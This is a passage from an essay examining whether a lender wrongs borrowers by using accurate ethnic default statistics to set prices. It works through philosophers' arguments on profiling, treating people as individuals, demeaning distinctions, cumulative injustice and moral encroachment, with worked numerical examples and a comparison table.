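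Pundik offers his own version in a later article, *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*. He asks why it seems wrong to use a neighbourhood's high rate of gun crime as evidence against a resident accused of such a crime. He answers that criminal courts implicitly assume that free actions have no probabilities. On this assumption, anything that makes an action predictable also makes it unfree, and people are not culpable for unfree actions. Evidence that predicts a crime therefore can't help to prove that someone is culpable for it.

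Compatibilists, who believe that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, would reject this demanding view of freedom. Pundik acknowledges that most philosophers who disagree with compatibilists also think free actions have probabilities. The view would also rule out much more than ethnicity. Pundik uses it to explain why courts are suspicious of evidence of previous convictions, and a lender that adopted it could hardly treat missed payments as a sign that someone would choose not to repay.

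The autonomy argument also applies only to actions people can be blamed for. Many borrowers default because they fall ill or lose their jobs, and a lender can predict such events without denying anyone's freedom. The argument is therefore stronger against using ethnicity to predict fraud than against using it to predict default.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Scholes quotes, has a less demanding standard. He thinks treating people as individuals means using all relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics about groups. An employer that rejected everyone from Group A without reading their CVs would fail this standard, but one that combined ethnicity with work history might meet it.

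Scholes replies that once an employer knows an applicant earned repeated promotions in their last job, the group's average productivity is no longer relevant. According to Phelps's formula, that is true only if work history measures ability perfectly. At a reliability of 0.9, the group average still has a weight of one tenth in the estimate. An employer may have a moral reason to ignore the group average, but its estimates would lose some accuracy.

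In her thesis, also called *You are not worth the risk*, Scholes recommends that organisations look for data on applicants' efforts and achievements, on things applicants can change, and on the applicants' own history. Ethnicity is none of these. Her main example is an employer that screens out smokers. A smoker who wants the job can quit, although Scholes considers that a serious restriction on their freedom. An applicant screened out for being from Group A can do nothing to become eligible.

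## What is wrong with the practice if the statistics are accurate?

Suppose a lender's records are accurate for every group and it reads each applicant's whole file. As before, each default costs the lender $5,000, and it charges every borrower the expected loss. In the first lending example, a blind model estimated a 2% risk of default for everyone with a good file, so the lender charged each of them about $100. An aware model estimates the risk at 2.7% for those in Group A and 1.3% for those in Group B, so the charges become about $135 and $65.

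The extra $35 correctly reflects the average losses on good-file borrowers from Group A. Philosophers disagree about whether charging it wrongs those borrowers. Most of the debate concerns police who use race to decide whom to stop, so some of the arguments change when applied to a lender.

### Treating people as individuals

A common objection is that the lender should judge applicants as individuals, not as members of a group. Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, answers that nobody can judge people without generalising. Even an applicant's own missed payment counts against her only because other people who missed payments went on to default.

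Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, agrees that it would be absurd to condemn every judgement based on group membership. She imagines a five-year-old who has lost her mother in a supermarket and assumes that a stranger in uniform works there and will help. The child has judged the stranger by apparent group membership and has done nothing wrong.

This does not make every accurate generalisation acceptable, and Schauer does not claim otherwise. He thinks people tend to give race more weight than the evidence supports, which can be a reason to ignore it even when it is relevant. That worry applies more to a police officer than to a well-tested model, whose developers can check how much weight it gives ethnicity.

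Lippert-Rasmussen defines treating people as individuals as using all reasonably available relevant information about them. By that definition, a model that uses ethnicity or national origin does better than one that leaves it out, because it uses an extra relevant fact. He does not conclude that all statistical discrimination is harmless. According to Lever, he thinks that when it is wrong, it is wrong for some reason other than its use of statistics.

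Beeghly gives the counterexample of a man who grew up in an isolated sect. From a bus, he sees a gay rights protest and thinks the protesters are degenerates. He has no better information and cannot get off to find any, so by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition he may have treated them as individuals. Yet he has clearly wronged them. The definition also fails to explain why the duty to treat people as individuals matters. Someone who ignores relevant facts about a cup in her cupboard wrongs nobody, even though she fails to treat the cup as an individual.

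Lippert-Rasmussen can accept both points. As Beeghly notes, he thinks wrongful discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and he does not think failing to treat people as individuals is wrong in itself.

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson explains why the duty applies to people and not to cups. People shape their own lives through their choices, and respecting them means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of those choices. He cites the writer Anthony Walton, a "mild-mannered English major" who felt that others saw him as no different from Willie Horton, a notorious Black murderer. A lender that assigned everyone in Group A a 10% risk without opening their files would disrespect them in the same way.

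In Eidelson's view, however, respect never requires anyone to ignore a relevant fact, and it can require them to consider race. University teachers in the United States are more likely to reply to white men who ask for guidance. Having a mentor is therefore weaker evidence of initiative in a white man than in other students, and an admissions committee that ignores race will misjudge students' initiative. Similarly, if banks used to turn away members of Group A, a short credit history may be weak evidence of how an applicant from that group handles money.

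Beeghly replies that the man on the bus may pass this test too. The man has no evidence about the protesters' lives, and he condemns their choices without denying that they can choose. But Eidelson does not claim that his test covers every wrong. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (Eidelson, 2015), he argues that discrimination can also disrespect people's equality, and the man on the bus does not regard the protesters as his equals.

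### Distinctions that demean

Eidelson accepts that a country's history can make a racial distinction insulting even if the distinction is not disrespectful in principle. Social meaning is central to Deborah Hellman's theory. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she contrasts separating school pupils by surname with separating them by race. Pupils choose neither trait, but in a country with a history of segregation, separating them by race marks some of them as inferior. Hellman argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans people in this way.

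She has applied the theory to policing, in work that Mogensen discusses in *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*. Profiling Black people as likely criminals matches an old stereotype, so it goes beyond the statistic behind it and suggests that Black people are naturally disposed to crime. The theory would explain why few people objected in 2002 when investigators assumed that the sniper attacking people around Washington was white. Hosein (2018) also argues that context matters, and that profiling white men may be permissible even though profiling African Americans or Muslims is not.

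Mogensen objects that a secret profile seems to send no message, yet most opponents of profiling would still think it wrong. Eidelson is willing to accept that profiling might be permissible if it were both secret and harmless. The problem matters for lending because lenders rarely publish their models.

Hellman can reply that an act may demean people even if no one intended it to and no one feels insulted, just as an insult behind someone's back is still an insult. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to apply. If neither intentions nor feelings determine whether a surcharge demeans Group A, people who interpret the country's history differently may disagree about whether it does.

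### Adding to earlier injustice

Mogensen looks for an explanation that covers secret profiling. He begins with a minor form of unfairness, which occurs when three conditions hold:

- someone treats a person worse because of a judgement about what that person deserves, based on a trait such as race;
- the person is not responsible for having the trait;
- the person is not responsible for the fact that others use the trait against them.

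The third condition explains why police may look for a South Asian suspect when a victim says the mugger was South Asian. If the man they detain is the mugger, his own crime is the reason they are looking for someone South Asian. According to Mogensen, men who pay more for car insurance do suffer this kind of unfairness, but it is slight and other considerations can outweigh it.

Mogensen uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why profiling Black Americans is much worse. Many torturers each turn a dial once, and each turn increases an electric shock by too little for the victim to notice, but together the turns cause agony. Each torturer has still acted wrongly. Mogensen argues that unfair acts against Black Americans likewise combine to keep the whole group in a lower position, so each act is more serious than it looks in isolation. For example, between 1991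 and 2000, New Jersey police stopped Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist, more than 50 times on his way to or from work without giving him a ticket.

A reviewer pointed out that people's contributions to racial oppression vary widely, unlike the torturers', and asked why the smallest should count as serious wrongs. Mogensen answers that if some torturers had turned the dial further, they would deserve more blame, but the others would still have done wrong. This is persuasive, but a lender can't use it to decide how much weight to give a $35 surcharge, which is a small contribution for one borrower but not for a bank with a million customers.

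Another objection is that profiling may help Black people, since they are disproportionately the victims of crimes by other Black people. Mogensen replies that an act can contribute to a group's oppression and still benefit the group overall. He concedes that large enough benefits could justify profiling.

### Why race may differ from other categories

In *Racial Profiling and the Political Philosophy of Race*, Lever argues that accurate racial statistics encourage false beliefs about causes. A profile shows that a group and a crime are correlated, but not why. If the group is large and its members have little else in common, people may conclude that race itself explains the crime. They may also forget that most members of the group are innocent.

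She tests this by imagining that white people are more likely to drive drunk, so police pay special attention to white people leaving bars. She expects widespread protest and demands for proof that the policy works. Police could stop only a few of the people who fit the profile, so officers might choose drivers based on their own prejudices, such as a dislike of old cars or foreign number plates. Profiling a serial killer as white raises less concern because the profile applies to very few people, and police are usually looking for someone who has already killed.

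The point about officers' prejudices does not apply to a lender that uses one formula for every applicant, but the worry about false beliefs does, at least if staff or the public learn that ethnicity raises the price of a loan.

Lever also objects to how profiling distributes burdens and benefits. Young Black men bear most of the burden of racial profiling, while white people, who are the majority, get much of any extra safety. In the lending example, each good-file borrower from Group A loses $35, which pays for Group B's discount. A defender can reply that Group B was subsidising Group A under the blind model. Lever would answer that the two subsidies are not equivalent if past injustice has left Group A worse off, because further burdens on that group carry more moral weight.

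Williams (2010), in *Risse and Zeckhauser on Racial Profiling*, imagines a society where platinum blondes have no history of oppression but have a higher rate of a serious sexually transmitted disease. Williams argues that doctors would still not be justified in profiling them. The example is convincing if profiling means treating blondes with suspicion, but much less so if it means offering them a free test. Doctors do something similar when they screen Asian patients for diabetes at a lower weight than other patients, and few people call that unjust.

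### A defence of profiling

In *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser defend some police profiling while supporting strong measures against racial inequality. They assume that membership in certain racial groups correlates with certain crimes, and that police who use this fact prevent more crime for the same cost and disruption. They agree that profiling is pointless if race adds no predictive value to other information. They also condemn police abuse, which they treat as a separate problem.

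The main reply to critics of profiling is that most of the harm attributed to it comes from background racism. Lever (2007) describes two arguments for this claim. The first is that police abuse and racial injustice would continue if profiling stopped. The second is that white people would not mind being profiled, which suggests that Black people's resentment has more to do with racism than with profiling.

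Lever thinks the second argument is based on the wrong question. White people may not mind being classed as white, but they probably would mind being classed with people whom the police consider prone to crime. She also argues that profiling makes racism worse, because it encourages people to associate crime with Black people and may discourage Black people from working in white neighbourhoods or joining the police.

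Risse replies that victims of crime also have a complaint if the state does not try hard to protect them. Lever answers that if the aim is to help Black victims, the police should concentrate on protecting them rather than on treating Black people as suspects.

Neither side has measured how much profiling adds to racism, which is partly a factual question. But even if Risse and Zeckhauser are right about the cause, their conclusion does not easily follow. A cook who knowingly serves peanuts to a guest with an allergy cannot blame the allergy for what happens. Likewise, a police force that profiles people in a society it knows to be racist is responsible for some of the resulting hurt.

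### Can an accurate belief be wrong?

Some philosophers think that believing group statistics can be a problem, as well as acting on them. In a 2011 paper, Tamar Gendler discusses a dinner that the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted at his Washington club in 1995. A white woman took him for a member of staff and told him to fetch her coat. If most of the Black men at the club were staff, she was relying on a real base rate.

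Gendler argues that people in a society divided by race face a dilemma. If they ignore racial base rates, their predictions are less accurate. If they absorb the base rates, stereotypes come to mind automatically, and they either misjudge people or have to spend effort correcting themselves.

Rima Basu, Renée Bolinger and others try to resolve the dilemma with a view called moral encroachment. They argue that the more a mistake would wrong someone, the more evidence a person needs before accepting a claim. A 90% chance may be enough to believe that a shop is open, but not that a stranger at a party is a servant. On this view, the woman at the club never had enough evidence for her belief, so she did not have to choose between morality and the evidence.

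Critics such as Georgi Gardiner reply that evidence alone should determine what people believe, and that moral stakes should affect only what they do. A lender can follow this advice. Suppose it earns $500 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default. It breaks even at a risk of 9.1%, so it would refuse an applicant whose estimated risk is 10%. If it also counted a $300 harm to each applicant it refused who would have repaid, the break-even risk would rise to 13.8% and the applicant would get the loan, although the estimated risk would still be 10%.

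Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Franklin might reasonably have resented the woman's assumption even if she had kept quiet and he had discovered it some other way. This is plausible when a person holds the belief, because people care what others think of them. It is harder to see how a number in a database could wrong an applicant before anyone uses it.

A credit model does not hold beliefs in the ordinary sense. Its output of 10% is an estimate of the chance that the applicant will default, not a claim that they will, so moral encroachment does not directly apply as a rule about when to accept such a claim. Some philosophers, including Sarah Moss, extend moral encroachment to probabilities, but they must then explain why an accurate estimate should change when only the stakes do.

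The view is more convincing when the lender refuses everyone whose estimated risk is above a limit. The lender then treats all of them as if they would default, although most would repay. A loan officer who sees the label "high risk" may also come to think of the applicant as a defaulter. A lender that instead charges each borrower according to the estimated risk does not have to treat anyone as a defaulter.

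Gendler's dilemma is also less severe for a credit model. A developer can use ethnicity to test the model but leave it out of pricing. Stereotypes then don't affect the prices as they might affect a person's judgment, though proxies can still carry some of the same information. The model still loses accuracy, because without ethnicity it misprices credit for both groups. A language model that screens CVs is more like the people Gendler describes, because it has learned associations from text that nobody intended it to use.

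### Applying the arguments to one lender

The table applies each position to the lender that charges good-file borrowers from Group A $35 more. It assumes the aware model is only slightly more accurate, as in the US lending audit.

| Position | Is the surcharge acceptable? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Schauer | Yes, in principle | Evidence that the lender gives ethnicity too much weight |
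| Lippert-Rasmussen | Yes, unless it does too much harm | How much the surcharge hurts Group A and helps Group B |
| Eidelson | Yes, if the file still counts properly | A social convention that makes the distinction insulting |
| Hellman | No, if it demeans Group A | The group's history and the stereotypes about it |
| Mogensen | Probably not, if Group A is oppressed | Whether predicting default is a judgement about what people deserve |
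| Lever | No, if Group A is already disadvantaged | Strong evidence that the surcharge prevents a grave injustice to others |
| Risse and Zeckhauser | Their defence does not settle it | A separate argument for using race outside policing |
| Basu and Bolinger | Possibly, since it is a price and not a refusal | Whether staff treat the score as a belief about the applicant |

Mogensen's answer depends on why people default. If the score is meant to show who keeps promises, it is a judgment of what applicants deserve, and his argument applies. If it mostly predicts illness and job loss, it is not such a judgment. The surcharge then does not meet his first condition, and he counts an act as part of a pattern of oppression only if it is already unfair. This result is awkward because the borrower pays the same $35 either way.

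Risse and Zeckhauser say that their argument does not directly apply to areas such as employment. Police have to make quick decisions to protect public safety, whereas in most other areas decision-makers can gather much more information about each person. Lenders usually can too, and they are protecting their profits. Attributing the harm to background racism would not help the lender's case much either, since the surcharge costs the borrower $35 however the borrower feels about it.

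The small gain in accuracy matters to anyone who weighs benefits against harms. When the lender charges exactly the expected loss, the aware model shifts about $26,000 in charges from the 770 good-file borrowers in Group B to the 740 in Group A, but raises no extra money from the two groups combined. If Group A is poorer, the loss probably hurts its members more than the gain helps Group B. The case for the aware model would be stronger if better prices stopped many people from taking loans they could not repay.

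The answers also change if the lender refuses everyone with a risk above 2%. The aware model would then refuse all 740 good-file applicants from Group A and accept all 770 from Group B. It would avoid 20 defaults by refusing 720 people who would have repaid. Eidelson could no longer easily approve of the model, because a record of paying bills on time would not help an applicant from Group A get a loan.

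Hellman, Mogensen and Lever object mainly to burdens on groups that already have low status or suffer injustice. These objections would be much weaker if Group A were historically privileged, even with the same default rates and the same surcharge. US and European discrimination laws would still generally forbid the surcharge, because they protect members of every ethnic group. Supporters of protecting every group need a further argument, for example that lenders and courts cannot reliably decide which groups are disadvantaged enough to deserve protection.
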